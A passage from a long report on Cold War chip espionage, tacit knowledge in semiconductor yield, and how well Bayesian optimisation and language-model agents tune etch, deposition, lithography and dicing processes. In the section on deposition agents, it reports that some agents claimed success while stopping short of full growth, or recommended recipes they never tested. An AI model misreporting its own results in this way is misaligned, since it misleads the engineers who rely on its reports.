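The last two rows matter most for yield. A working sample proves that one set of conditions succeeded once, but it doesn't show how many of its neighbours on the wafer failed, or why.

### Buying the factory piece by piece

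The Soviet Union acquired Western chipmaking equipment as well as samples. According to the white paper, its intelligence services and trade officials used front companies and false export licences to obtain more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, covering every stage from preparing the silicon to final testing. In one year in the early 1970s they obtained 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 diffusion furnaces, 10 mask aligners and three chip testers. The next year they obtained 24 more crystal growers, 64 furnaces and one tester, among other things.

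A fab needs more furnaces than testers, but 163 furnaces to four testers suggests that the buyers were thinking more about output than finding faults. They did understand the value of test equipment, since a later shopping list set aside 4.5 million roubles for an American memory-chip tester to copy and use. The white paper reports that they got it and saved several hundred man-years of work.

The Soviet military programme as a whole, which covered aircraft and missiles as well as electronics, collected about 100,000 documents a year and used about 20% of them in its research projects. The Soviet Union also bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon before 1980, when this was still legal, and as many as 100 million finished Western chips a year. In a 1982 report, reprinted by the Congressional Research Service (1982), the CIA expected collectors to go after complete manufacturing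 processes next.

Malashevich and Malashevich describe a much smaller supply. They write that the secret services obtained a few samples "only to look and feel", and that Soviet engineers had to design and reproduce everything themselves. This may be true of the early 1960s, when Zelenograd was starting, but it is harder to reconcile with the later figures unless most of the machines went to other factories.

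### How far behind

Estimates of the Soviet lag vary:

| Period | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–1980 | 0 to 3 years, in development at Zelenograd | Malashevich and Malashevich |
| Mid-1970s | 10 to 12 years | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Late 1984 | 4 to 6 years in microprocessors, 3 to 5 in memory chips | CIA |
| 1985 | 4 to 6 years | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
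| Late 1980s | 7 to 10 years | Asia Times |

*The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), the CIA's report on a conference it sponsored, put the Soviet lag in information technology as a whole at five to ten years. The 1985 white paper had a political purpose, and a shrinking gap supported the case for stricter controls, so it may exaggerate the fall from 10–12 years to 4–6. Most of the disagreement probably arises because the estimates measure different things. Malashevich and Malashevich compare the dates when new designs appeared. The CIA's figures for 1984 do much the same for civilian products, but the agency added that the lead in memory chips would be at least several years longer if its estimate included quality and production capability.

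Memory chips best show the difference between laboratory and factory production. Malashevich and Malashevich say that Angstrem matched Intel in 1979 with a 64-kilobit chip. The CIA thought samples existed by the early 1980s, but in 1987 it was still reporting a considerable effort to improve low yields on the chip. Even if Angstrem's date is right, a Soviet laboratory could produce a modern design years before a Soviet factory could produce it well.

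The CIA judged Soviet yields to be far below Western levels, though it gave no percentages. It cited an estimate that, with American processes and equipment, the Soviet industry could produce more than ten times as much in its existing floorspace.

In 1985 the CIA noticed that an unusual number of Soviet processors were made from several small chips where a Western firm would have used one larger chip, and blamed poor manufacturing. Smaller chips are less likely to contain a killer defect. If a fab had 10 killer defects per cm², for example, the Poisson yield formula gives a yield of 14% for a 0.2 cm² chip and 61% for a 0.05 cm² chip. Splitting the larger design into four and testing the pieces separately would make most of the silicon usable, but the processor would be slower and bulkier.

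### East Germany's megabit chip

East Germany had the same ambitions with far fewer people. The CIA's earlier *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* reported diffusion furnaces so bad that a factory stopped using them. It also identified East German mask aligners, which line up each new pattern with the one beneath, as a main cause of low yields. In September 1988 the head of the Carl Zeiss Jena combine presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a sample one-megabit memory chip. By then Toshiba had been mass-producing such chips for about two years.

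By the time production ended after reunification, the factory in Dresden had made only tens of thousands of the chips. In October 1989 the state's chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, told the ruling Politburo that the country's microelectronics cost several times the international level and needed more than 3 billion marks a year in subsidies. These costs suggest poor yields, but smuggled machines were also expensive, and the cost of a whole factory was spread over very few chips.

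Spying still helped East German industry. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, matched the information that East German informants sent home from 1970 to 1989 to industries. They found that industries that received more information then narrowed their gap with West Germany in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. Without espionage, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been several percentage points wider. Most of the benefit came from a small number of valuable items, and industries already close to West Germany's level gained more.

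The study covers the whole economy, and productivity gains in chemicals or machinery may require less unwritten knowledge than gains in chips. Still, it is strong evidence that documents have some value without the people who wrote them.

### Tacit knowledge and its rivals

There are at least six other explanations for the lag, and most of them are partly true.

Chips kept improving while Soviet and East German engineers copied them. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a country that is always four years behind makes chips with a quarter as many transistors as the leader's. The 1987 conference concluded that even a successful follower would probably stay at least one generation behind. Copying also became harder as circuits grew, and the white paper predicted that engineers would soon have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections per chip.

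Central planning discouraged learning. Managers earned bonuses for meeting quantity targets on time, so they avoided changes that might interrupt production. Design institutes and factories worked separately, and products sometimes had to be redesigned because the factory could not make them. Secrecy also kept engineers from learning what colleagues elsewhere were doing. Some of the missing know-how may therefore have existed inside the Soviet Union among people who were not allowed to share it, which would make it relational tacit knowledge, tacit because of state secrecy.

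Materials were poor, and the CIA's clearest example comes from a related technology, a memory made of wires with a magnetic coating. A Japanese company built a complete factory in Yerevan, supplied extensive documentation and handed over the plant in December 1976. The plant was rated at 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its rated output for that period. The CIA blamed low-quality Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. So a factory with good machines and good documents can fail for a reason that has little to do with its workers' skill, although someone still had to know how pure the metal needed to be.

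Export bans hurt, since smuggled tools arrive without a service engineer. But Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, argued that the Soviet Union's internal obstacles "dwarf" any embargo the West could devise. He thought what mattered was whether a country could absorb a technology, spread it beyond a few showcase plants and improve it. Where Soviet engineers were already strong, as in much of the military sector, they learned well from foreign technology. Glitz and Meyersson's result for industries near the frontier is consistent with this.

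Sabotaged equipment probably explains little of the Soviet lag. *The Farewell Dossier* (2008), a reprinted account by Gus Weiss, a former White House official, describes how the United States planted faulty technology, including rigged chips, for Soviet buyers in the early 1980s. But Weiss estimated that the Soviet Union was more than a decade behind in computers and microelectronics before this happened.

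The lack of civilian customers is a stronger explanation. In the West, military buyers took only about 3% of chips by number, according to the 1987 conference. Soviet industry worked mainly for the military, so it made far fewer chips. In 1985 the CIA cited an American market analysis firm's estimate that companies outside the communist world had shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. It suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or 60,000 to 600,000. A single Western firm with a tenth of that market would have made 10 to 100 times as many as the Soviet Union. At Irwin and Klenow's learning rate of 20% per doubling of cumulative output, and ignoring anything learned from others, that difference in experience alone would make Soviet chips two to four times as expensive to make.

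Malashevich and Malashevich date the growing lag to about 1980 and describe a vicious circle. There was too little money for ordinary factories, so Zelenograd's experimental plants had to make chips in volume, which left them less room to develop new processes.

All of these explanations involve tacit knowledge to some degree, because low volume and poor materials matter partly by keeping engineers from learning. No surviving figure separates the effects. The Soviet record is good evidence that designs, documents and machines together do not guarantee a good yield, but weak evidence that a lack of experienced people was always the cause.

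### Why the bomb was different

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium bomb that Klaus Fuchs and other spies had described. The copy worked the first time, four years after the original. The first Soviet counterpart of Intel's 8080 processor, which went on sale in 1974, appeared by 1978, so the processor took no longer to copy than the bomb.

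The difference was that a four-year-old design was worth much more for a bomb than for a chip. The 1945 bomb design was still a formidable weapon in 1949, but by 1978 Intel had followed its 1974 processor with a new generation. A state also needs only a few working bombs and will pay almost anything for them, whereas a fab that gets one good chip in a hundred has failed.

The Soviet bomb project also depended on skilled people. Soviet physicists checked the stolen data and could have designed a bomb of their own, and German specialists, including the chemist Nikolaus Riehl, helped to produce pure uranium metal. Holloway (1994) estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* that espionage saved only one or two years. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and first tested one nearly six years later, in October 1952, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Stolen documents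 seem to have helped the Soviet Union most by showing excellent scientists which approaches would work.

### An AI with every document

An AI system that had read every recipe, manual and patent, but could not ask the engineers who wrote them, would share some of the Soviet copyists' problems. It would have to find settings that suit its own tools and materials, and learn from wafers which deviations are harmful. Reading more would help it deal with impure gases only if someone had recorded the required purity and the system had an instrument to measure it. It would also need a fab that made enough chips to learn from.

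Other parts of the Soviet experience would not apply to an AI. It could read and compare all 100,000 documents in a year's haul, whereas the Soviet military programme used a fifth of them. It would not have to keep one institute's results secret from another, and it would not risk losing a bonus if an experiment delayed production. If "every document" included a chipmaker's own machine logs and records of failed lots, the AI would start with far more than the Soviet Union ever stole, because those records contain much of what cannot be learned from a finished chip.

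A company using AI to compete with TSMC would be chasing a moving target, as Shokin was. AI systems that only had to keep making an existing chip would have a fixed target, as the builders of the bomb did, though they would need millions of chips.

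## How well AI finds process recipes

An AI system that had every document would still have to find settings that work on its own tools. Finding them is probably the easiest part of a process engineer's job to test software on, because a recipe is mostly a list of numbers and a microscope can measure the result.

### The task

Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) at Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools, built a test of this kind in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*. Their example is a plasma etch that cuts a deep, narrow hole through a film of silicon dioxide. The recipe has 11 settings, such as pressure, gas flows, radio-frequency power and wafer temperature.

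The settings interact. Fluorocarbon gases etch the oxide but also leave a Teflon-like coating that protects the mask and the walls of the hole. Too much coating stops the etch before it reaches the bottom, while too little lets the hole bulge in the middle or the mask wear away. An engineer can add oxygen to thin the coating, but may then have to change the power to save the mask, which alters the shape of the hole again. The hole must meet six targets at once, including its width at the top, the difference in width between top and bottom, and the height of the remaining mask.

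A real trial costs more than $1,000 for the wafer, tool time and electron microscopy. Engineers typically test about a hundred of the many trillions of possible recipes. Programs that play chess or Go can generate millions of practice games cheaply, but a program searching for recipes has only a few dozen or a few hundred results to learn from.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is an algorithm for finding a good recipe in few trials. It fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the result of any untried recipe and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A formula uses both numbers to choose the next trial. The algorithm then updates the model with the new result and chooses again.

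The model is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, describe a common version. It starts from a distance r between two recipes:

r² = (difference in setting 1 / ℓ₁)² + (difference in setting 2 / ℓ₂)² + …

Each ℓ is a length scale, which is roughly how far that setting can move before the result changes a lot. The correlation ρ between the two results is then

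ρ = (1 + √5 × r + 5r²/3) × exp(−√5 × r)

The correlation between two recipes is 1 when they are identical, 0.52 when they are one length scale apart, and 0.14 when they are two apart.

Suppose that before any trials the model expects every recipe to score 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and that the first trial scores 70. If the measurement is exact, the forecast for another recipe, whose correlation with the first is ρ, becomes

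prediction = 50 + ρ × (70 − 50)

standard deviation = 20 × √(1 − ρ²)

A similar recipe with ρ = 0.9 now has a prediction of 68 and a standard deviation of 8.7. A very different one with ρ = 0.1 has a prediction of 52 and a standard deviation of 19.9. One common rule picks the recipe with the highest value of

prediction + c × standard deviation

where c controls how much the algorithm explores. If c is 1, the similar recipe wins by 76.7 to 71.9. If c is 2, the different one wins by 91.8 to 85.4, because it might turn out much better than anyone expects. With more trials, the algorithm does the same calculation with matrices.

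Having few data hurts most when there are many settings. If two recipes differ by half a length scale in one setting, their correlation is 0.83, so a trial of one predicts the other well. If they differ by that much in all 11 settings, the correlation is 0.23, and a trial of one reduces the standard deviation of the prediction for the other by less than 3%. A few dozen trials therefore leave the predictions for most possible recipes almost as uncertain as before. The algorithm also has to estimate the 11 length scales from the same few dozen results, and if it gets them wrong, it will underestimate the uncertainty for some recipes and waste trials on others.

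### The etching game

To test whether such algorithms could beat engineers, Kanarik and colleagues turned the etch into a game. A player submitted a batch of one or more recipes, and a simulator returned the six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch another $1,000, amounts estimated from real costs. The player who met all six targets at the lowest cost won. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting all six.

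Six process engineers with PhDs played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. Three people with no relevant experience also played. The engineers submitted four recipes at a time on average and nearly always changed only one or two settings at once. They improved quickly at first and then struggled to meet all the targets together. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. A senior engineer won, at a cost of $105,000.

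The researchers then ran three versions of Bayesian optimisation 100 times each. Each run began with 32 random recipes, continued one recipe at a time, and was stopped if it reached $105,000 without success. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer, and 11 of those used the version with a Gaussian process.

The costs that the paper reports look easy to compare, but they are different kinds of number:

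| Player | Cost to reach the target | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Best engineer | $105,000 | Cheapest of the six engineers |
| Algorithm alone | $739,000 | A single run, the only one allowed to continue past $105,000 |
| Best engineer first, then the best algorithm | $52,000 | Median of 100 runs |

So the paper gives no median cost for an algorithm alone, and $739,000 could be far from typical. At the game's prices, that amount would buy 385 recipes if the 32 random ones counted as a single batch. This is still far fewer than the roughly 33,000 that random guessing would need on average, so the algorithm was learning, but too slowly to compete.

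The algorithm did badly mainly because it had no physics built in. The 32 random recipes probably all missed the target by a wide margin, and the algorithm had no information that more oxygen would thin the coating, which an engineer knows before the first trial. The rules also favoured people somewhat. The algorithms did not use the pictures, and they submitted one recipe at a time at $2,000 each, whereas a batch of four cost $1,250 per recipe.

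Kanarik and colleagues next had the winning engineer start the search, then give an algorithm the results so far and a narrower range for the settings. The narrower range helped a lot even without the results. A random recipe within it had a 0.27% chance of success, about 90 times higher than in the full range. The researchers estimated that random guessing within it would beat the engineer's cost 13% of the time, compared with 11% for the best algorithm in the full range.

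When the engineer handed over at the earliest of the five points tested, each of the three algorithms still failed to beat the engineer in more than half of its attempts. Later handovers did better up to the third point, where the Gaussian process version had a median cost of $52,000. After that, the total cost rose again because the engineer's extra recipes cost money but gave the algorithm little new information. The engineer's experience was most useful for finding the right region, and the algorithm was better at the fine-tuning that had frustrated all the engineers.

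The study's main weakness is that it tested recipes only in a simulator. The researchers adjusted the simulator to match real etching data, but the match was only qualitative, and a real chamber would add drift and differences between wafers. The target also came from a single etch, and the savings changed when other engineers started the search. Still, the simulator gave everyone the same problem and allowed hundreds of repeats, which would have cost far too much with real wafers.

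### Language models and a simple deposition process

Kanarik and colleagues expected that adding engineering knowledge to the algorithms would allow earlier handovers. Large language models are an obvious source of this knowledge because they have learned from a great deal of engineering text. To use one this way, researchers build an agent, a program that passes the model's requests to a tool and returns the results until the model stops making requests.

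Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested agents on atomic layer deposition. This process exposes the wafer to two gases in turn. Each gas reacts only until it has used up the available sites on the surface, so every full cycle adds the same thin layer. The agent has to find the shortest dose time for each gas that still fills the surface.

This is a much easier problem than the etch. It has two settings instead of 11, and for most of the tests the simulated reactor was a short formula:

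growth = full growth × (1 − exp(−k₁t₁)) × (1 − exp(−k₂t₂)) / (1 − exp(−k₁t₁ − k₂t₂))

Here t₁ and t₂ are the two dose times, and k₁ and k₂ describe how quickly each gas reacts. For a fast process with k₁ = 5 and k₂ = 4 per second, doses of 0.2 seconds give 42% of full growth, and doses of 2 seconds give more than 99.9%.

Yanguas-Gil tested agents built on o3 and GPT-5, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025. The agents tuned five processes from two starting guesses, with ten runs for each combination. They reported success in all but one run, and half of the final recipes were within about 2% of full growth. Most searches took at most 10 to 15 trials, about as many as people needed in published experiments. An earlier Gaussian process search needed almost ten times as many, but it also chose how long to flush out the gases between doses, so the comparison favours the agents.

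The results depended heavily on the starting guess. When the agents started from 2 seconds, which was already enough for the fast processes, they mostly had to confirm the guess. Starting from 0.2 seconds on a slow process, GPT-5 stopped at an average of 86% of full growth and still reported success every time. On another process, o3 needed an average of 21 trials without a starting guess, and a single hint, such as the approximate vapour pressure of a gas, cut this to 13 to 16.

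The agents also often missed a serious fault. Yanguas-Gil changed one process so that it was no longer self-limiting and the film kept growing for as long as the gas flowed. The agents noticed the fault in 3, 6 and 5 out of 10 runs at the three strengths tested. Their written reasoning was mostly sound, but in the runs where they missed the fault, they had usually not tried long doses. In one set of runs, three of the ten final recipes used settings that the agent had never tested. Yanguas-Gil concludes that for fully automated tuning the agents have no significant advantage over simpler algorithms, though they can respond to requests in ordinary language.

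### An unfamiliar chemistry

A model that tunes atomic layer deposition may be repeating its training data. To rule this out, Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) used invented chemicals in *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*. Their agents controlled a simulated reactor and could read its pressure and the weight of the growing film. They had no target to reach, but had to describe how the chemicals behaved. The researchers compared the agents' findings with the rules programmed into the simulation and, for the most complex chemistry, with a reference run carried out by an expert who knew the answer.

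When two chemicals reacted quickly, the agents found self-limiting growth in all three runs. In a harder test, one reaction was slower and one chemical had a lower vapour pressure. Finding full growth then required heating that chemical from 300 to 550 kelvin and keeping the pulse on for at least 40 seconds. Every agent settled for a weak growth mode instead, and doubling the reactor time from one hour to two did not help.

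A rule of thumb that a single layer of material weighs 10 to 50 nanograms per square centimetre did help, because an agent could use it to tell that its film was suspiciously light. Still, only one of three runs found the right answer. Another raised the temperature until the chemical broke down and mistook the resulting film for self-limiting growth. The third stayed stuck. With four chemicals, each run found some of the possible reactions and missed others.

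Three runs per test are too few to estimate a success rate, but the failures resemble those in Yanguas-Gil's study. In both, the agents stopped exploring once they had an explanation that fitted their data. Engineers make the same mistake, but experience helps them recognise when a result is too small to be right.

### Correcting a lithography mask

Writing lithography recipes is a task closer to a real engineering job for language models, because the recipe is partly a program. Light blurs small patterns, so corners come out round and lines too short. Chipmakers compensate by distorting the pattern on the mask, a technique called optical proximity correction. The recipe specifies what the correction software should change. It may contain thousands of lines of rules for particular shapes, and a new rule that fixes one spot can spoil another.

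In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model process manuals, tools for examining the layout and access to the commercial correction software Calibre. After each trial the model wrote down what it had learned, including any evidence against its earlier conclusions, and consulted these notes before the next trial. The test used 20 small pieces of layout from a free 45 nm design library, half from the transistor gate layer and half from the lowest wiring layer. Each method had ten trials per piece. The aim was to reduce the largest distance between the edge of a printed shape and its intended position, without worsening the average error or the sensitivity to focus and exposure by more than 2%.

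| Method | Largest error, gate layer | Largest error, wiring layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| Best of six other agents | 16.5 nm | 17.8 nm |
| VPEvolve without learning from its trials | 8.1 nm | 16.1 nm |
| Full VPEvolve | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

These results are averages over ten pieces of layout. Bayesian optimisation did badly because it could adjust only a fixed list of numerical settings, and the problem often required a new rule. Language models have an advantage here because they can write new rules.

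The gain on the wiring layer is much less impressive, and an error of 15.7 nm would probably still be unacceptable on a real 45 nm chip. It is also unclear how much the notes helped. The version that did not learn from its trials achieved about 80% of the improvement on the gate layer and 93% on the wiring layer. When Li and colleagues compared their notes with a rival agent's from the same starting point, theirs did better on average, but the confidence intervals included zero on both layers.

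Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the manuals, layout tools and engineering guidance that the full and simplified versions shared, though the study did not test these separately. It ran each case only once and printed no wafers, so the errors it reports are the software's predictions.

### Whether the search still needs an expert

None of these papers reports testing the new models on the etching game, so there is no direct evidence on whether a language model can replace the engineer for the first few dozen recipes, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

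*La Agente Óptima* (2026), which presents an agent for running automated laboratories, reviews several chemistry studies. In one, a search for a better catalyst involved 25 settings and was limited to 160 experiments. A language model concentrated on a narrow group of mixtures and made reasoning errors that only people caught, while a team of experts explored more widely and found a catalyst that was better on average. In another, Bayesian optimisation did better when a language model suggested the early experiments, though a language model alone sometimes matched or beat this combination.

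The second of these chemistry results resembles the human-first strategy, with the language model in the engineer's place. This approach probably works best where the useful knowledge is in textbooks, as in atomic layer deposition, where textbooks explain how to recognise a full surface. But even there, the agents needed fewer trials when someone gave them hints, which were ordinary facts that an engineer working with that gas would know.

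More capable models may not need these hints, and the models in the deposition studies are already old. The lithography study gives a small reason for caution. Li and colleagues also tried six other language models from different developers, and all did worse than the fairly small model in the main experiment, averaging 7.7 to 10.3 nm on the gate layer against its 5.4 nm. But those runs used less of the models' reasoning ability and left less room for the history of earlier trials, so a fairer comparison might reverse the order.

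An expert also decides what to search for before the search begins. Some of this work is now built into the software as manuals, narrower ranges and scoring rules, but a person still wrote those. So far, language models seem to let experts hand over the search earlier, but they don't seem to have removed the need for experts.

### Fast substitutes for simulation

If real trials are expensive, an algorithm could learn from simulated ones. Simulating a plasma means tracking ions and reactive gases through the chamber and down into the hole. In the etching game, a single simulation took up to ten minutes on 16 processor cores, even with a coarse grid to save time. At ten minutes each, the 35,000 random recipes the researchers used to measure the odds of success would take about eight months to run one after another.

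A surrogate model is a neural network that imitates a simulator. Engineers run the slow simulation for many recipes, then train the network to predict the simulation's output from its input. According to NVIDIA's *One Giant Leap for AI Physics*, such models can predict new cases in seconds. At two seconds each, the 35,000 recipes would take less than a day. NVIDIA reports that Lam Research is using its technology to speed up simulations of plasma reactors, but the announcement gives no accuracy or speed for Lam's model. Applied Materials, another American toolmaker, advertises that faster computing lets some of its simulations run up to 35 times faster, so that a week's study finishes the same day. It also says it turns the results into models that respond almost immediately.

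A fast substitute can only be as accurate as the simulator it copies. The simulator simplifies the physics and needs values that nobody can measure directly, such as how likely a particle is to stick when it hits the wall of a hole. Engineers therefore have to calibrate the simulator against real wafers. They etch a few, cut them through the features, photograph the cross-sections with an electron microscope and adjust the unknown values until the simulated shapes match the photographs.

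*Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) describes one way to do this with very few photographs. Bosch etching cuts deep trenches in silicon by alternating between a gas that etches and a gas that coats the walls. The method looks for one set of simulator values that matches the measured depth and wall angle under several conditions, because values fitted separately to each photograph could match them all and still fail to predict new results. A language model proposes values, with a short physical reason for each, until a statistical model has enough data to be reliable. The same order, with general knowledge first and statistics later, worked in the etching game.

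Besides matching the photographs, the simulator must predict the results of new recipes. An optimiser makes this harder by favouring recipes that look unusually good, some of which look good only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose 1,000 recipes are equally good and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 2 nm. The best-looking recipe will then seem about 6.5 nm better than it is. Engineers can reduce the problem by running the most promising recipes on real wafers, adding the results to the model and searching again.

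The review *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* describes using simulated experiments to choose which real ones to run and in what order, with the real runs serving increasingly as checks. It states that this does not replace manufacturing.

### Results on a real machine

The strongest result on production equipment is for laser dicing, which cuts a finished wafer into separate chips at the end of the line. Leeftink and colleagues, some of whom work for the equipment maker ASMPT, used Bayesian optimisation to choose 11 settings for three passes of an industrial laser. The cut had to be fast and narrow and leave strong chips without cracks or chipped edges. Process experts chose how much each quality should count. The algorithm used only cheap microscope measurements until it found a promising range of settings, then added tests that break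 chips.

On product wafers, the standard recipe cut 3.70 wafers an hour but chipped half of the cutting lines. An engineer fixed this at the cost of speed:

| Recipe | Wafers per hour | Cutting lines with chipped edges |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.70 | 50% |
| Standard recipe, improved by an engineer | 3.01 | 1% |
| Best recipe tried during the automatic search | 2.81 | 2% |
| Recipe predicted by the final model | 3.25 | 10% |
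| Predicted recipe, improved by an engineer | 4.03 | 5% |

The automatic search alone found a recipe 8% faster than the engineer's, but it chipped more edges, though still within the limits. The 34% gain took another round of work by a person. Here the computer found the region and the engineer did the final tuning, the reverse of the order in the etching game. The chips were about equally strong, but with 10 to 15 measurements per side the study could have missed a modest difference. The model also failed when the researchers asked it for an especially fast recipe, which cracked the corners of 16% of the chips.

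The search took about three weeks and four wafers, whereas an engineer usually takes two to four weeks and two or three wafers. The search didn't save time or material, but a technician could run it. That may be valuable in a fab where skilled engineers' attention is scarce, as Hatch and Mowery found.

Dicing is also unusually well suited to this method. A laser can try a different recipe on each part of a wafer, so the first 117 rounds of the search used only two wafers. A plasma etcher treats the whole wafer at once, so each new recipe normally needs a new wafer or at least a piece of one.

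Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, describes a laboratory reactor for atomic layer deposition that an agent can operate through a small set of permitted commands. This shows that language models can be connected to real deposition equipment, but the tuning results above came from the simulated reactor.

### From one step to a thousand

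In all of these tests, someone had already decided what a good result was. The etching game had six targets, like those a chipmaker gives its toolmaker. In a fab, integration engineers have to set those targets, and sometimes the best way to fix a difficult etch is to change the film that an earlier step deposited. An algorithm that optimizes only the etch can't find that solution.

These methods can't practically search the whole process at once. Leeftink and colleagues regard 11 settings as close to the limit for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. A process with a thousand steps and ten settings per step would have 10,000 settings and 499,500 pairs of steps that might affect each other. Most pairs don't, but someone has to know which ones do, because a few hundred wafers provide far too little data to find out from scratch.

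Results also take longer to arrive in chipmaking. The laser operator could check a cut under a microscope immediately, while electrical tests come weeks after an etch. Yanguas-Gil warns that contamination or low yield can go undetected for several steps. An agent that gives different answers in different runs, or reports success without testing its final recipe, would be risky in that setting. Tracing a bad chip back to the step that caused it is also a different problem from tuning that step.

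If 500 plasma steps each cost $53,000 less to develop, as in the etching game, the total saving would be about $27 million, which is small compared with the $20 billion cost of a fab. Faster development would be worth far more, but it depends on how the steps work together. Applied Materials, which sells both the tools and the simulations, says the next challenge is predicting how thousands of steps interact.

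## How AI could learn what engineers do not write down

When yield falls suddenly, an engineer first has to find the faulty step, while an engineer tuning a recipe already knows which step she is working on. The clues to the fault are spread among the fab's computers, the engineer's own memory, her colleagues and other companies.

### One bad chamber

Suppose the yield of one product drops from 85% to 79% in a week. Many etchers have several chambers, and wafers from a single lot go through different ones. An engineer sorts the wafers by chamber and finds that in one etcher with four chambers, wafers from three of them still yield 85%, but those from chamber B yield 61%, with the dead chips in a ring near the edge. Software can do this sorting if the fab records which chamber each wafer went through.

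Finding out what is wrong with chamber B is harder. The engineer sees two brief pressure warnings in the alarm log. The maintenance history shows that a technician changed a sealing ring shortly before the trouble began. She remembers a similar ring of dead chips two years ago, when air was leaking into another etcher. A technician mentions over lunch that the new seals feel stiff. She calls the tool maker, whose field engineer has seen the same problem at two other fabs that received seals from the same batch. A leak test confirms that the new seal is leaking.

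| Clue | Does it leave a record? | What the record may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | Yes, in the tool's log | Why people dismissed earlier warnings |
| Maintenance history | Yes, often as a short note | How the seal went in, and which batch it came from |
| Memory of an earlier fault | Only if someone wrote up the cause | The leads that turned out to be wrong |
| Colleague's remark | No | Everything |
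| Call to the tool maker | In the tool maker's files | The fab may keep only the answer |
| Leak test | Yes | Why the engineer thought of testing for a leak |

Kaushik (2026) explains in *SemiFA* that all the major tool makers use the same communication standard for alarms, sensor readings and recipe settings, so these records should be fairly similar across fabs. Gaps in the records are harder to deal with. An AI could fill them by learning from more logs and reports, learning from the engineers themselves, or working out the cause of a problem afresh.

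### Learning from logs and old reports

To learn what a leaking seal looks like in sensor data, a model needs readings labelled as leaks. Fabs have a huge number of readings but few labels. Maintenance notes can supply rough labels, as *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes for machine bearings. Readings from shortly before a technician replaced a bearing probably show the fault, and later ones probably don't. But the label is wrong if the technician replaced a good part, and a fab technician who opens a chamber may change several parts at once, including good ones.

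Kaushik, a master's student with seven years in the chip industry, built a system that in principle covers most of the engineer's work. An image model sorts the pattern of dead chips into one of nine classes. The system then looks up the tool's alarms, its sensor readings and the most similar past cases, and a language model proposes causes and a change to the recipe. The system produces its report in 48 seconds, while an expert normally takes days or weeks to do a full failure analysis.

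The model classified 92.1% of 140 test images correctly, without anyone having to write a rule for what a ring looks like. However, a program drew about a third of the images in the whole collection, and five of the 14 wafers that the model passed as clean had defects.

The test of how well the system explains what caused a defect is much weaker. Kaushik used five cases and wrote the alarm logs and past cases himself, because fabs keep the real ones secret. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they were specific, useful and consistent with the evidence. They averaged 2.74 when the system had only a description of the defect and 3.60 when it also had the logs and past cases. The logs accounted for most of the gain. Nobody checked whether the explanations were correct, and a wrong one could still score well.

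Infineon, a German chipmaker, has tested an AI assistant on real records. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes the assistant, an agent for the laboratory where engineers examine failed chips. It breaks a question into steps, searches the database of past analyses and the company's internal wiki, and can call an image model that finds bubbles in a chip's packaging. The researchers asked it 15 typical questions, and another language model scored its answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with reference answers.

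The best setup averaged 3.6, while average quality was about 2 to 3. The 3.6 is probably a little high, since the researchers made more than 2,000 runs on the same 15 questions and some setups were bound to get lucky. They used open models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would presumably search better. But in early tests the choice of setup mattered less than how clear the question was and whether the agent could find the relevant information, and even a better model can't look up a cause that nobody recorded.

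Other developers have trained models on text about chipmaking. *SemiKong* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from two software companies and the tool maker Tokyo Electron. They started with Meta's Llama 3 and trained it further on 129 books and chapters and about 20,000 papers, with a focus on etching. They then used 50,000 practice questions, but OpenAI's models wrote both the questions and the answers, so this stage could hardly teach anything that only fab engineers knew. They report that SemiKong beat larger general models in a comparison that scored written answers on qualities such as clarity and practicality.

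*Micius-Flash* (2026) tests a smaller model, released in November, mainly on general knowledge, chip and circuit-board design, and coding. On the paper's own test of semiconductor knowledge, the model scored 49.7%, compared with 42.5% for a general model of the same size and 88.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model. Specialised training helped, but the more capable general model was far ahead. A chipmaker probably gains little from training its own small model on knowledge that is already in books, but it has private records that OpenAI lacks.

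The developers of these systems ran all the tests themselves, and only some of the tests resemble work in a fab:

| System | Task | Scored by | Result | Closeness to fab work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon's agent (Dobrovsky and colleagues) | 15 questions, with real records | Language model, against reference answers | 3.6 out of 5 at best | Real laboratory work on failed chips |
| SemiFA (Kaushik) | Sorting 140 images | Known labels | 92.1% correct | One part of a diagnosis |
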